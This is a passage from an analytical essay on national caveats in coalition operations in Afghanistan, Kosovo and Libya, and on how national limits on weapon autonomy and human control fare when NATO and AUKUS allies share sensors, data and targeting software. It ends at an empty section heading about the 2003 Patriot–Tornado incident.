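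Saideman and Auerswald studied why some governments imposed so many more caveats than others, interviewing about 85 officials and officers, including two former commanders of ISAF. Their explanation begins with domestic institutions. In a coalition government, several parties must agree to send troops, and the least enthusiastic can ask for conditions. Changing the agreement needs everyone's consent again, so the conditions tend to stay. A president or a prime minister with a majority can decide alone, and may impose many caveats or none.

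They checked this against the 16 countries with more than 500 troops in Afghanistan in December 2009. Of the eight they classed as coalition governments, all but Denmark had significant caveats. Among the other eight, Britain, the United States and Poland had loose restrictions, Spain and Romania had tight ones, and Australia fell in between. Canada and France loosened theirs over time.

The pattern fits the theory, but this is a weak test. The rules are secret, so the ratings of "tight", "medium" and "loose" are Saideman and Auerswald's judgements from interviews, press accounts and a few documents. They class Turkey as a coalition government, although a single party had governed it since 2002, before the period on which the article concentrates. For countries where one person decides, the theory needs a second part, which is that leaders impose few caveats if they care most about a mission's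 outcome and many if they care most about how their troops behave. Saideman and Auerswald derived this part from the interviews, so the same interviews cannot test it independently.

Canada is Saideman and Auerswald's best evidence for the second part of their theory, because its caveats depended on who was Chief of the Defence Staff. As ISAF commander, Hillier had so little influence over the Canadian battalion in Kabul that he called it "CAN'T BAT", a play on its usual abbreviation, CANBAT. When he became Chief of the Defence Staff in 2005, he gave commanders in the field far more freedom. Brigadier General David Fraser, who in 2006 led Canadian troops in their heaviest fighting since Korea, said that everything he did was "notification, not approval". Canada had a minority government at the time, and from the first part of the theory one might have expected it to add conditions, but Saideman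 and Auerswald reply that the opposition parties were too divided to agree on any.

*Fighting Against Allies* (Kingsley 2014), a doctoral thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, found more caveats than the first major study did, over 200 between 2002 and 2012, and reached a much harsher verdict. Kingsley's total is consistent with the generals' lower figures because she added up a decade of restrictions, while they described only the ones in force at the time. She also found that caveats constrained about a quarter of ISAF throughout, even as the force grew and shrank.

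Kingsley listed known caveats by country, category and unit, drawing on interviews, letters and the American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks released in 2010 and 2011. She then judged their effects against the military principle of "unity of effort", which holds that forces from different nations succeed only if they work towards the same end. She concluded that caveats had divided the coalition, delayed its objectives and helped the insurgents.

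Her estimate that a quarter of the troops were under caveats is valuable, and nobody else seems to have attempted one on this scale. But her figures for the share of troops start in August 2006, so less evidence supports the claim about the earlier years. She interviewed mostly New Zealand officers, along with David Barno, the American general who commanded the counter-terrorism forces in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2005. American cables probably record the caveats that annoyed Washington better than those that did not. The estimate also counts troops under any restriction, from a ban on combat to a limit that a commander rarely noticed.

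Her conclusion about the war is harder to support than her count. Judging how much caveats hurt ISAF requires knowing how it would have done without them, and the drug trade, Pakistan and the Afghan government also made its task difficult. Saideman and Auerswald's claim that caveats and troop limits together forced the United States to nearly double its force in 2009 has a similar problem.

The effect is much clearer in single incidents. In early 2006, a crowd attacked a small Norwegian base in Meymana, in north-western Afghanistan. (*NATO at War* places the riot in the spring, but *Norway, ISAF and the Faryab PRT* (2006), a leaked cable that the US Embassy in Oslo wrote three months afterwards, dates it to February.) The outgunned Norwegians called for help. ISAF had other troops nearby, mainly Germans, but their caveats confined them to their own areas. The British, who were then moving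 into Helmand at the other end of the country, eventually sent a relief force. A senior American general told Auerswald and Saideman that "it was a near thing".

Later that year, at a summit in Riga, the allies with geographic caveats agreed that ISAF could use their troops anywhere in an emergency. The agreement might have helped at Meymana, but it did little for planning, because nobody had defined an emergency and a commander could not plan an operation around troops who would come only if it was failing.

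Caveats also affected how many soldiers each country lost. By the end of 2009, Canada had lost 138 soldiers in action and had a contingent of 2,830, while Germany had lost 29 and had 4,245. The comparison is rough because it sets eight years of deaths against one month's troop numbers, and because the south was far more dangerous than the north. However, geographic caveats were meant to keep troops out of the south.

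### Target vetoes over Kosovo, restrictions over Libya

In Afghanistan, a German caveat bound German troops. In the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, one government's objection could stop an attack by everybody.

NATO, which then had 19 members, expected Serbia to give way after about two days of bombing, but it took 78. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air war, had assumed that politicians would give him objectives and let him choose the targets. In *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, Short recalled that political leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin instead approved fixed targets one at a time. He could attack tanks and other mobile targets whenever he liked, but he thought them irrelevant to his aim of putting pressure on President Milosevic and the people around him. He said an alliance of 19 gave him the "lowest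 common denominator". *Allied unity* (1999), a web page relaying a BBC report from that October, adds that he publicly criticised France for vetoing a number of targets.

GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a study by the US Congress's audit office, supports much of this. Roads, bridges, power grids and fuel depots were largely off limits at first. Because approvals came sporadically and for single targets, planners could not hit a whole system at once. Even at the end, commanders could approve only fixed military targets where they expected little civilian harm. Many American participants believed these limits had made the campaign longer and more destructive. But GAO observes that the allies stayed united throughout, "perhaps because of these doctrinal departures".

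Short was also speaking as a commander from the country that supplied about 70 per cent of the aircraft. The French and German governments saw the vetoes differently. If NATO bombed a power station in Belgrade, every member would share the blame, whichever air force dropped the bomb, so each government had a reason to want a say. The later proposal that a shared targeting system should follow its strictest member's limit would create a similar veto, but would make it permanent by writing it into software.

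Over Libya in 2011, the restrictions again applied mainly to each country's own aircraft. Dutch F-16s helped enforce the no-fly zone but did not bomb ground targets, while Danish and Norwegian F-16s did. Mello summarises a comparison of the three countries by the Norwegian political scientist Per Marius Frost-Nielsen, who tested three explanations: bargaining at home, pressure from allies, and leaders' fear of risk. Each fitted at least one country, but this is weak evidence with only three countries and three explanations. More usefully, he found that domestic politics helps to explain whether a government imposes caveats at all, while outside pressure accounts for the kind it chooses. If that is right, an ally that lobbies against a caveat is more likely to change it than to remove it.

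### The workarounds

The simplest workaround is to write a plan that does not depend on every member taking part. NATO drafted its early plans for Afghanistan broadly enough that members could opt in or out of particular missions and rules. When an unexpected order or a problematic target came up, commanders and governments relied on five other arrangements, each of which left a different person or government accountable for the outcome.

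Each contingent in a NATO operation names a red card holder, usually its most senior officer, who can refuse orders on its behalf. The officer works from instructions issued at home, but the red card is most useful for orders those instructions don't cover.

The best-known case came at the end of the Kosovo campaign, in June 1999. Russian troops had moved to Pristina airport, and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general Wesley Clark, ordered British troops to block the runways. The British general Mike Jackson refused. "I'm not going to start the Third World War for you," he told Clark. Clark appealed to the head of the British armed forces, Charles Guthrie, without success. Clark later wrote that nations could always override orders to their own forces and that everyone understood this.

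Pilots can usually call off their own attacks. In March 2011, British aircraft on their way to bomb a target in Libya turned back because there were civilians in the area.

Responsibility is fairly clear when a red card stops the action. Britain answered for the decision not to block the runways, and Clark could show that he had given the order. Responsibility is less clear when the operation goes ahead without the objecting country, which can withdraw from what is about to happen but cannot take back the intelligence or planning it has already contributed.

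The most common solution, and the one that causes the most resentment, is to give the task to a freer ally. Hillier often used other contingents in Kabul because the Canadians were so restricted. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led NATO's effort in the city in early 2004, sometimes had to find substitutes for Canadian troops while officials in Ottawa deliberated. At Meymana, the British took on the task that the Germans could not. A few years later, the Canadians were the freer ally, and Brigadier General Tim Grant could send them out of Kandahar to help the British in Helmand.

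The state whose troops carry out the task is responsible for how they do it, and the coalition commander is responsible for choosing them. The restricted ally has kept within its caveat and may have nothing more to answer for if its troops did nothing else, but often they took part in some other way. In the 2009 Kunduz strike, for example, a German officer ordered the attack and American aircraft dropped the bombs, even though Germany had the tighter rules.

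**Parallel commands.** Afghanistan had two operations at once. ISAF did stabilisation and, later, counter-insurgency, while the American-led Operation Enduring Freedom hunted terrorists. A government could support the first and stay out of the second, as Germany's mandate for ISAF required. Each command was formally responsible for its own raids, but the distinction between the two blurred very quickly, as Saideman and Auerswald write. They fought in the same country and against some of the same people, and several allies belonged to both. Germany's rule about reconnaissance pictures was an attempt to restore the separation.

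During the Kosovo air campaign, an American task force called Noble Anvil controlled the use of American aircraft alongside NATO's own air headquarters. According to GAO, it was also responsible for all of NATO's targeting. This parallel command kept American forces clearly under American direction, but it left unclear who was responsible for a badly chosen target, because an ally's pilot could be sent to a target that American staff had prepared and politicians in five capitals had approved.

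An officer on exchange in an ally's unit can take part in operations that the home country has not joined. The House of Commons rejected military action in Syria in August 2013, and in September 2014 it approved air strikes against Islamic State only in Iraq. It did not approve strikes in Syria until December 2015, but in July 2015 the Ministry of Defence confirmed that British aircrew serving with allied forces had already taken part in strikes there.

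The government held that embedded personnel act as part of the host's forces and under its chain of command, while remaining subject to British law. Parliament had voted on what British forces would do, and on this view the aircrew's missions were not a British operation. Many members of Parliament had not thought the vote allowed this. Legal responsibility may well have moved to the host, as it can when an exchange pilot flies an ally's drone, but ministers in London remained politically responsible and had to explain why they had not told Parliament.

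Embedding officers in a partner's unit could also sidestep a national limit on autonomy without anyone breaking it. A British officer embedded in an American drone unit would work with whatever autonomous functions the United States had approved. If Britain wanted its own limit to apply to the officer, it would have to say so in the terms of the exchange.

When the rules are unclear, commanders can ask their capitals for guidance. *NATO at War* gives an example from Bosnia in January 2002, when American commanders asked Washington what to do about six terrorism suspects whom the Bosnian government had to release. They waited a couple of days for a yes or no, partly because a Pentagon lawyer wanted to make recommendations outside the lawyer's job and partly because staff did not want to disturb the Secretary of Defense after seven in the evening. Meanwhile, protesters gathered outside the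 prison. Canadian commanders in Kabul in 2004 sometimes waited 24 hours or more for an answer.

When a commander calls home for permission, responsibility in principle moves to the person who says yes, but it is not always easy to find out who that was. Major General Andrew Leslie, who commanded the Canadian contingent in 2003, had to ask Ottawa before operations that might cause significant collateral damage or casualties. He nearly always got permission, often immediately. Bill Graham, the defence minister at the time, told Saideman and Auerswald in an interview that he did not remember having to approve any of these operations. Senior officers had evidently dealt with the requests, so a rule that looked like political control usually left the decision within the military.

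A sixth way around a caveat is to ignore it. Colonel Roger Housen commanded the Belgian contingent in Kabul in 2003 and 2004. His work for ISAF included collecting heavy weapons in the dangerous Panjshir Valley, but his caveats restricted Belgian troops to the airport and headquarters, and no ally would provide an escort. When the defence minister refused him an exception, Housen took Belgian troops to the valley anyway. Belgium had no procedure for checking what he did and would have found out only if somebody had died.

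### Limits on bases and intelligence

A country that sends no forces to an operation can still limit it by withholding intelligence. For years, Britain had helped the United States locate boats suspected of smuggling drugs in the Caribbean so that the US Coast Guard could stop them and arrest the crews. In September 2025, American forces began destroying such boats and killing the people on board. In November, CNN reported that Britain had suspended this intelligence sharing because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. The British government declined to discuss intelligence matters, and US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the report was false.

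If the report is right, Britain shared boats' positions when they were used for arrests and stopped when the same information was used for missile strikes, much as Germany had with its reconnaissance pictures. Britain withheld the information altogether, which presumably made ordinary arrests harder too. A state that cannot control how its ally uses data may have no milder option.

In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, allies also limited how American forces could use their bases. Britain stayed out of the opening American and Israeli strikes. On 1 March, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that American forces could use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose", which was to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots and launchers. Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for the campaign.

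The Spanish limit is easier to enforce because it depends only on whether an aircraft takes off from Rota for Iran. Britain's depended on what the bombers attacked several hours after takeoff, when they were under American command. With a limit like Britain's, the host has to rely on seeing the target list or on its ally's word. It would have to rely on them even more if the weapon could choose among several kinds of target after launch, because a list agreed beforehand would not show which of the possible targets the weapon attacked.

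### The case for caveats

Governments that restrict what their contingent can do are often choosing between sending it with restrictions and sending no contingent, though commanders tend to compare it with an unrestricted one. NATO depends on its members to volunteer troops, and *NATO at War* argues that if members had to take part in everything, they would vote against most missions. Reluctant governments agree to the rest of a mission because they can stay out of the dangerous part.

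There is good evidence that some governments were near the limit of what they could commit politically. The Dutch government fell in 2010 over whether to stay in Afghanistan. Without the restrictions on their aircraft, Germany and Norway might have contributed nothing to the Kosovo campaign. Troop numbers were also only part of what an ally contributed. An official Norwegian inquiry into the country's role in Afghanistan found that its troops had not changed the overall situation there. Norway's most important aim had been to keep good relations with the United States and help NATO stay relevant, and a government with that aim has little reason to accept every risk its allies want it to take.

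The argument does not justify every caveat. Canada and France both loosened theirs and stayed, France even though the mission was fairly unpopular at home, so at least some of their restrictions had not been a condition of taking part. A restricted contingent is also not always better than none. When Auerswald and Saideman asked Hillier about a heavily restricted force moving to southern Afghanistan, he expected it to have no effect on the fighting and thought it might meet with disaster. Other officers thought such a force could at least guard bases. The argument is most convincing when a government declares its caveat early, since a commander can find work for troops whose limits are known. At Meymana, the difficulty was partly that the Norwegians needed help from whichever forces were stationed nearby.

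### How far the comparison with autonomy limits goes

Like a caveat, an autonomy limit is a national rule that commanders must plan around. It may also be vague, and allies may discover what it means only during an operation. For example, Germany's principle that humans decide over life and death could work like an undeclared caveat if a German officer reads it more strictly than the allies had assumed. Where one country owns the whole weapon, the solutions used for caveats still work. If a German brigade may not send a loitering munition to search a valley for tanks, the commander can ask an American brigade that has approval to do so. The Americans then answer for the attack, as the British would have answered for any shooting at Meymana.

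The comparison begins to fail when several countries supply parts of the same attack. A caveat binds a unit, which planners can identify and leave out. An autonomy limit applies to a function, such as choosing which vehicle to attack, and in a shared targeting chain that function may depend on one country's radar, another's software and a third's drone. In the earlier example, State A required a person to approve every engagement, and its software ranked the truck that State B's drone destroyed. Giving the task to B does not remove A's contribution, because the drone's decision already relies on A's software. To remove that contribution, the coalition would have to do without the software.

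State B's drone may also leave too little time for a veto. Jackson had time to argue with Clark, and Clark had time to telephone London. A red card holder has to know that a particular attack is coming and have time to object, and with the drone neither may be possible. Canadian officers found a 24-hour wait galling, and calling a capital is useless when the target is a truck that will be gone in two minutes. The objector would have to decide before launch whether to accept the kinds of target, the area and the duration, when nobody could yet describe the individual attacks.

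National caveats and limits on autonomy also differ in whom they protect. Most of the caveats in Afghanistan kept a country's own soldiers out of danger, and the allies who took their place suffered more casualties. A rule that a person must approve each attack mainly protects the people the weapon might hit, and it may put the state's own troops at greater risk if the operator has to stay within radio range. An ally that takes over such a task accepts more of the blame if the weapon hits the wrong target, but not necessarily more danger.

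The data caveats most resemble the problem autonomy creates. Germany tried to control what others did with its pictures, and Britain reportedly stopped sharing boat positions when it could not control how they were used. In both cases, a person could look at a picture or a position and decide whether to pass it on. When a radar feeds a classifier that feeds a drone, nobody decides each time whether to pass the data on, so the restriction has to be built into the connection before the first target appears.

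## What happens to a national limit when sensors, data and software are shared

How far a country can keep its own limits on autonomy in a shared network depends on what the allies have connected. If an ally sends a ship a symbol on a map, the ship's crew can still make every decision about its own missiles. But a crew that takes over an ally's drone in flight also takes over its cameras, software and possibly weapons, with any limits the owner has built into them.

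### Tracks and remote firing

Most sharing between aircraft and warships starts with a track, which is a computer's running record of one object's position, course, speed and probable identity. Sharing a track over a data link such as Link 16, the network that NATO aircraft and ships commonly use, takes roughly five steps:

1. A ship's radar picks up a series of echoes.
2. The ship's computer groups the echoes that seem to come from one object and estimates where the object is heading.
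3. An operator or an automatic rule gives the object an identity, such as friend, neutral, unknown or hostile.
4. The ship sends the result to the network as a short coded message. If several ships are following the same object, normally only the one with the best data reports it.
5. Allied computers draw a symbol on their own screens.

The message contains a conclusion but not the radar data behind it. An officer on another ship who sees a hostile symbol usually cannot tell whether a person studied the object or an automatic rule labelled it hostile because it had left an air corridor. National limits still work fairly well here, because the second ship will normally look for the object with its own radar before firing.

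That independent look can disappear when a ship fires on another unit's sensor data. An ordinary track is too coarse to guide a missile. If it updates every 12 seconds, an aircraft flying at 300 metres per second moves 3.6 km between updates. To hit targets beyond their own radar's view, ships therefore exchange faster and much more precise measurements. In "launch on remote", a ship fires using another unit's data and then picks up the target with its own radar. In "engage on remote", the other unit's data guides the missile throughout, and the firing ship may never detect the target. Its captain still gives the order, which meets a rule that a person must approve every engagement, but everything the captain knows about the target comes from someone else's equipment.

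### Handing over a drone

NATO's STANAG 4586 standardizes the messages that pass between drones, their control stations and military command networks. It defines five levels of interoperability and lets a unit use a drone that belongs to another unit, possibly from another country.

| Level | What a unit can do with another unit's drone |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive its pictures and other data through an intermediate system |
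| 2 | Receive them directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control the cameras or other payload |
| 4 | Also fly the drone, except for launch and recovery |
| 5 | Control everything, including launch and recovery |

The standard defines a handover as the transfer of control "from one controlling authority to another". In a typical handover, the receiving crew checks that its station can communicate with the drone, asks for control and gets the current crew's agreement. It then confirms that the drone responds before the current crew gives up control. The drone's payload may be a missile, since the standard's messages also cover weapons.

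Levels 3 to 5 assume that the allies have a concept of operations for letting outsiders use the drone, but the standard does not supply one or specify how skilled the operators must be. According to the standard, compliance "enables, but does not achieve full interoperability".

Suppose a crew from State A, which requires a person to approve every engagement, takes over a drone from State B at level 4. B's software lets the drone attack by itself inside an approved area. A's crew can follow A's rule only if their station can switch that function off and someone has told them it is on. The missing concept of operations would be the place to settle this.

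Countries may adopt the standard in whole or in part, so a country could leave the weapons messages out of its drones. This rather crude limit would stop an ally from firing the drone's missiles through the standard connection, but not from using the drone's pictures to aim its own missiles.

### One program for everyone's targets

In March 2025 NATO bought the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting program from the American company Palantir. NCIA, the agency that buys NATO's information technology, announced the purchase in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), which lists "intelligence fusion and targeting" among the program's functions, along with planning and faster decisions. The purchase took six months from the first outline of the requirement, and NCIA counts it among the quickest in NATO's history.

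Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that American regional commands were already heavy users of Maven. By August 2025, Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, was using Maven across the command, according to the Joint Warfare Centre (2025). The centre directs NATO's largest exercises and was training its staff to bring Maven into them. Vice Admiral Morley was more cautious. Janes quoted him as saying that NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us" and needed to be careful about how data goes in and comes out.

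Targeting programs of this kind generally work as follows:

1. Allies feed in satellite images, drone video, tracks and written reports.
2. Machine-learning models search the images for objects and give each find a label and a score.
3. The program merges finds that seem to be the same object and puts them on one map.
4. Staff filter and rank the results, and propose some of them as targets.
5. An officer approves a target, and the program sends it to a unit that can attack it.

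Allies on a data link each view the tracks through their own software, but allies using a shared program all depend on the same models and settings. NATO did not explain in its announcement who chooses them.

Some allies want alternatives. Ruitenberg (2026) reports in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* that the French Army has built Berthier, its own large language model for staff officers, and planned to try out a French AI command system in a NATO exercise in June 2026. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use advanced military AI without the United States, though adoption among them is uneven. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads the NATO command that develops new capabilities, thinks Europe's realistic short-term goal is more control over its own data and over decisions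 about sharing it, according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*. That control would let a government attach conditions to its pictures before they enter the program, but it wouldn't help the government find out how the program labels them.

### Trials of shared control

Under their AUKUS defence agreement, Australia, Britain and the United States have gone furthest in controlling each other's machines. In October 2024, operators in the United States steered autonomous craft near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay steered craft off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. In July 2025 the three countries and Japan used underwater sound signals to give tasks to a large uncrewed submarine. Sound travels at about 1.5 km per second in seawater, so an order to a craft 15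 km away and its reply take about 20 seconds in total. A rule that depends on constant supervision would be hard to apply to such a craft, whoever owned it.

A larger exercise began in late 2025, although some commentators date it to February 2026. The Australian Department of Defence announced it on 19 February 2026 in *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play*. More than 200 people tested about 30 new systems on Australia's east coast, and an Australian one-way attack munition, the OWL-B, hit a target at range. The announcement does not cover who authorised the strike, how much the munition did by itself, or whose rules applied.

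At a British army experiment in March 2026, a shared command hub passed sensor data between the forces of the three AUKUS countries in near real time. In August the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described a trial in which Australian and American underwater communication equipment worked together. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026) describes the aim as a "cohesive trilateral fleet of uncrewed systems" with a shared approach to command software.

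NATO's trials are larger, but the partners work together less closely. NATO (2026) counted 300 uncrewed systems and representatives of 36 navies at an exercise in Portugal that September. In October the alliance spent two weeks in Latvia connecting sensors, command systems and weapons. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) quotes Lieutenant General Marcus Annibale, who said the targeting part creates "a shared targeting picture across nations and systems" and gives commanders options that are "timely, trusted, and traceable". This would remove one of the main obstacles to checking an ally's work if "traceable" means that an officer can see which sensor and which model produced a target, but it would come too late to help that officer if it means only that investigators can reconstruct the strike afterwards.

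The US Army wants the same kind of connection along NATO's eastern border. In December, Major General Christopher Norrie described the goal as "one kill web, nation-to-nation across the eastern flank" (Adamowski, 2026, *US Army, European allies weaving ‘nation-to-nation kill web’ on NATO’s eastern flank*). A kill web is a network in which any suitable sensor can supply data to any suitable weapon, so planners may not know in advance which countries will contribute to a particular attack.

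### Four ways to keep a rule and lose its effect

UN delegates use the term "nominal human control" for cases where designers include a person mainly to satisfy a policy. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of the British defence ministry's laboratory, describes this as an illusion of control, in which the person lacks the time, understanding or ability to influence the system. The paper draws on several years of NATO research, which identified six conditions for control: freedom to choose, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each is a matter of degree, and sharing sensors, data and software can weaken several of them even when a person's approval is still required.

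**The restricted ally supplies data but does not fire.** In the earlier example, State C's radar detected the truck that B's drone destroyed, presumably with a driver inside. C complied with its ban on machines attacking people only if the ban covers just C's own weapons. If C only wanted to keep its own forces from carrying out such attacks, the ban achieved its purpose. If C objects to machines killing people at all, it did not, and C would also have to restrict the use of its radar data. That is difficult once a program has merged C's track with three others, because nobody can easily separate them again.

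In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* (2026), independent researcher Oktenli identifies three parties that could plausibly be held responsible for such a strike: the state whose weapon fired, the state whose sensors supplied the target, and the commander whose network settings fixed the threshold for attack. He complains that nobody designates one of them in advance.

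**The officer approves a target without seeing the source.** Intelligence services often share a conclusion but withhold the evidence for it, to protect an informant or to hide how sharp a satellite's pictures are. An officer from State A may receive a building's coordinates, the description "weapons store" and the rating "high confidence". The officer can check the map, the rules of engagement and the likely harm to the neighbours, but not whether the building contains weapons.

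A conceptual paper by US Army researchers Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) adopts Article 36's premises and describes how army commanders and their subordinates make sure they understand each other. Before a mission, subordinates restate the order in their own words and explain in detail how they will carry it out, so the commander can correct them. An officer who receives a one-line target from an allied program has nobody to question in this way.

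Officers relied on secret sources long before anyone automated targeting, and they can always refuse to act on them. An ally can also clear one foreign liaison officer to see the source and vouch for it. Both remedies work for a few targets a day, but with hundreds, the liaison officer has time to vouch for only some, and there may be no analyst to ask how the conclusion was reached.

**One state's engineers choose the threshold.** A classifier typically gives each object a score, and the program displays the objects that score above a threshold. In an invented example, 1,000 vehicles cross a valley in a day, and 50 of them are military. At a threshold of 0.5, the software flags 45 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones, so about a third of its flags are right. At 0.9, it flags 30 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so three quarters of its flags are right, but the other 20 military vehicles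 are not shown to anyone.

Either setting could be sensible. State A's engineers might choose a cut-off of 0.5 because a person in A approves every engagement and can reject false alarms. When B's drone uses the same list, B has nobody to reject them, so a cut-off that was cautious under A's rule becomes reckless. No one has broken a rule or made a mistake by their own country's standards.

A shared network can bypass a national limit that slows weapons down. Commanders in Afghanistan gave urgent tasks to allies that did not have to call their capitals for permission. A network can do this automatically by sending each target to the available weapon that can attack soonest. If A's weapons always wait for a person's decision, the network will rarely select them. A's rule will remain in force but apply to fewer and fewer attacks.

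A coalition commander could in principle insist on waiting, but Oktenli objects that allies automate the chain precisely so that it runs faster than a commander can deliberate. He is largely right about defence against fast weapons. If the target is a bridge that could as easily be struck the next morning, however, the commander has plenty of time, and the coalition would be choosing to skip A's officer.

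### Twelve drones in a minute

In a hypothetical attack, twelve drones reach a base within 60 seconds. State A requires a person to approve each interception, and that person needs 15 seconds to look at a drone and decide. One person can review four drones in that time, leaving eight unreviewed.

The base can let the remaining eight through, shoot them down without review, or tell the reviewer to hurry. At five seconds each, one person can approve all twelve. A human then approves every interception, as A's rule requires, but spends only a third of the time A thought necessary for each.

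More staff would also make it possible to review all twelve drones in a minute. At 15 seconds each, the reviews take 180 seconds of work, so three people can finish in time if they start at once and review different drones. Coalitions may lose this advantage by adding approvals. If three allies each require their own officer to approve every drone, the work rises to 540 seconds, and finishing in a minute takes nine people.

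These drones carry nobody, so most governments would probably accept an automatic defence against them, as they do against missiles approaching a ship. The same calculation applies to twelve trucks, which may have people in them. Boardman and McNeish accept that there may be more systems than people can supervise, and that control in advance may then be the only feasible option. They add that how and when people set the limits then matters much more. In a coalition, the person who sets them may be an officer from another country.

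Different limits could also give an enemy useful information. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), also by Oktenli, points out that an adversary can provoke a mixed force and watch which allies' machines respond. A few cheap drones might show that one country's ships fire at once and another's wait for an officer. Oktenli also worries that a machine with a permissive limit could draw a more cautious ally into a fight before the two governments have spoken.

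### Three stages, each right 95 per cent of the time

In another illustrative case, three countries each perform one stage of an attack. C's radar has to follow the right object, A's software has to classify it correctly, and B's drone has to find and hit that same object. Each stage is right 95 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the whole chain is right with a probability of

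0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

or about 86 per cent. Something goes wrong in roughly one attack in seven, although each government can truthfully report that its own part is 95 per cent reliable. To bring the whole chain up to 95 per cent, each stage would have to be right about 98.3 per cent of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. Smoke that degrades the radar operator's picture may also degrade the drone's camera image. The chain would be right 95 per cent of the time if all three stages always failed together, and 85 per cent of the time if no two ever did. The 86 per cent figure, which assumes independence, is therefore close to the worst case and too low for stages that tend to fail together.

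An error may prevent an attack rather than kill the wrong person, for example when a radar loses the truck. But a national test of one component cannot show how often the combined system hits something it shouldn't. Boardman and McNeish recommend reassessing systems when they are joined into a larger one, and watching for behaviour that none of them showed alone. This would require A, B and C to let each other examine equipment that they may prefer to keep secret.

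### How people treat machine recommendations

A human check helps only if the person sometimes disagrees with the machine for good reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence against it.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to targeting. Participants playing drone operators saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to classify one from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then gave its opinion. It disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it did, and became substantially less accurate. The task left people very unsure of their own judgement, which probably made them easier to sway. An officer who cannot see the source of a target is in much the same position.

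In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, some with advice they believed came from an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore make some officers worse at checking a machine's advice.

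Training does not seem to remove the problem in medicine. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI diagnosed written cases and could consult a chatbot's advice. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those given sound advice. The trial had only 44 participants, but they were professionals in their own field.

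None of these experiments put trained targeting staff in a multinational headquarters or tested whether people treat an ally's software differently from their own. Officers from different countries could differ a good deal in how often they overrule the machine, even with the same rule and the same screen. The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* cites polls in which trust in AI was quite high in India and Turkey and quite low in Japan and among traditional NATO allies, though polls of the public are a weak guide to officers.

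### Better identification, and the rules against sharing

The arithmetic is very different from that of the three-stage chain if the allies use their data to answer the same question. Suppose three countries each decide independently whether a vehicle is a military truck, each is right 95 per cent of the time, and the coalition follows the majority. The majority would be right about 99.3 per cent of the time. A drone's side view of the vehicle may show a red cross that a satellite missed. A government that withholds its pictures to preserve its own limit could make a mistaken attack more likely.

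In July 2025, for example, the three AUKUS countries ran jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft, using data from all three nations' sonobuoys, which are floating listening devices that aircraft drop into the sea. The Australian government reports that forces could locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. It gives no figures and doesn't claim that they made fewer mistakes, but more listening devices probably do help.

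The gain in accuracy depends on the three answers being independent. People often adopt a machine's answer, so if analysts from all three countries see the same program's label before deciding, the coalition has something closer to one opinion than three. The coalition would do better to have each analyst record a judgement before seeing the label or the others' views. That takes time, so it suits a planned strike much better than defence against a drone attack.

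NATO wants much more sharing. Its revised AI strategy aims for "growing interoperability between all AI systems throughout the Alliance", according to NATO's summary, and its 2025 data strategy treats data as a strategic asset, according to Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025). Oktenli writes as though the technical part were largely finished. An alliance intelligence official quoted by Wentling (2026), in *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*, was less satisfied, saying in May 2026 that the 32 allies share even commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

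In November Vandier reportedly said that outdated security policies limit the sharing of classified information and hold back NATO's use of AI. His exact words are uncertain because the source, *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), is from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet that was relaying another publication, Rapporteur. The complaint is at least consistent with what the intelligence official said in May.

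For now, secrecy rules keep some national data out of allies' strikes, whether or not the government that owns the data has thought about autonomy. The same rules keep an approving officer from seeing why a building is on the list. Looser rules could let that officer look at the original picture, but they could also let the program use the picture to find targets for every other ally, including those that do not require an officer to look at it.

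## Four incidents in which allies depended on each other's decisions

Allies relied on one another's targeting information long before today's software, and inquiries and courts have examined some of the results closely. In four incidents between 2003 and 2017, an American missile battery shot down a British aircraft, a German colonel had American aircraft drop bombs, Dutch pilots attacked a target that American analysts had prepared, and German aircraft photographed a site before a coalition strike. A machine identified the target only in the first incident.

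### The Patriot battery and the Tornado, 2003

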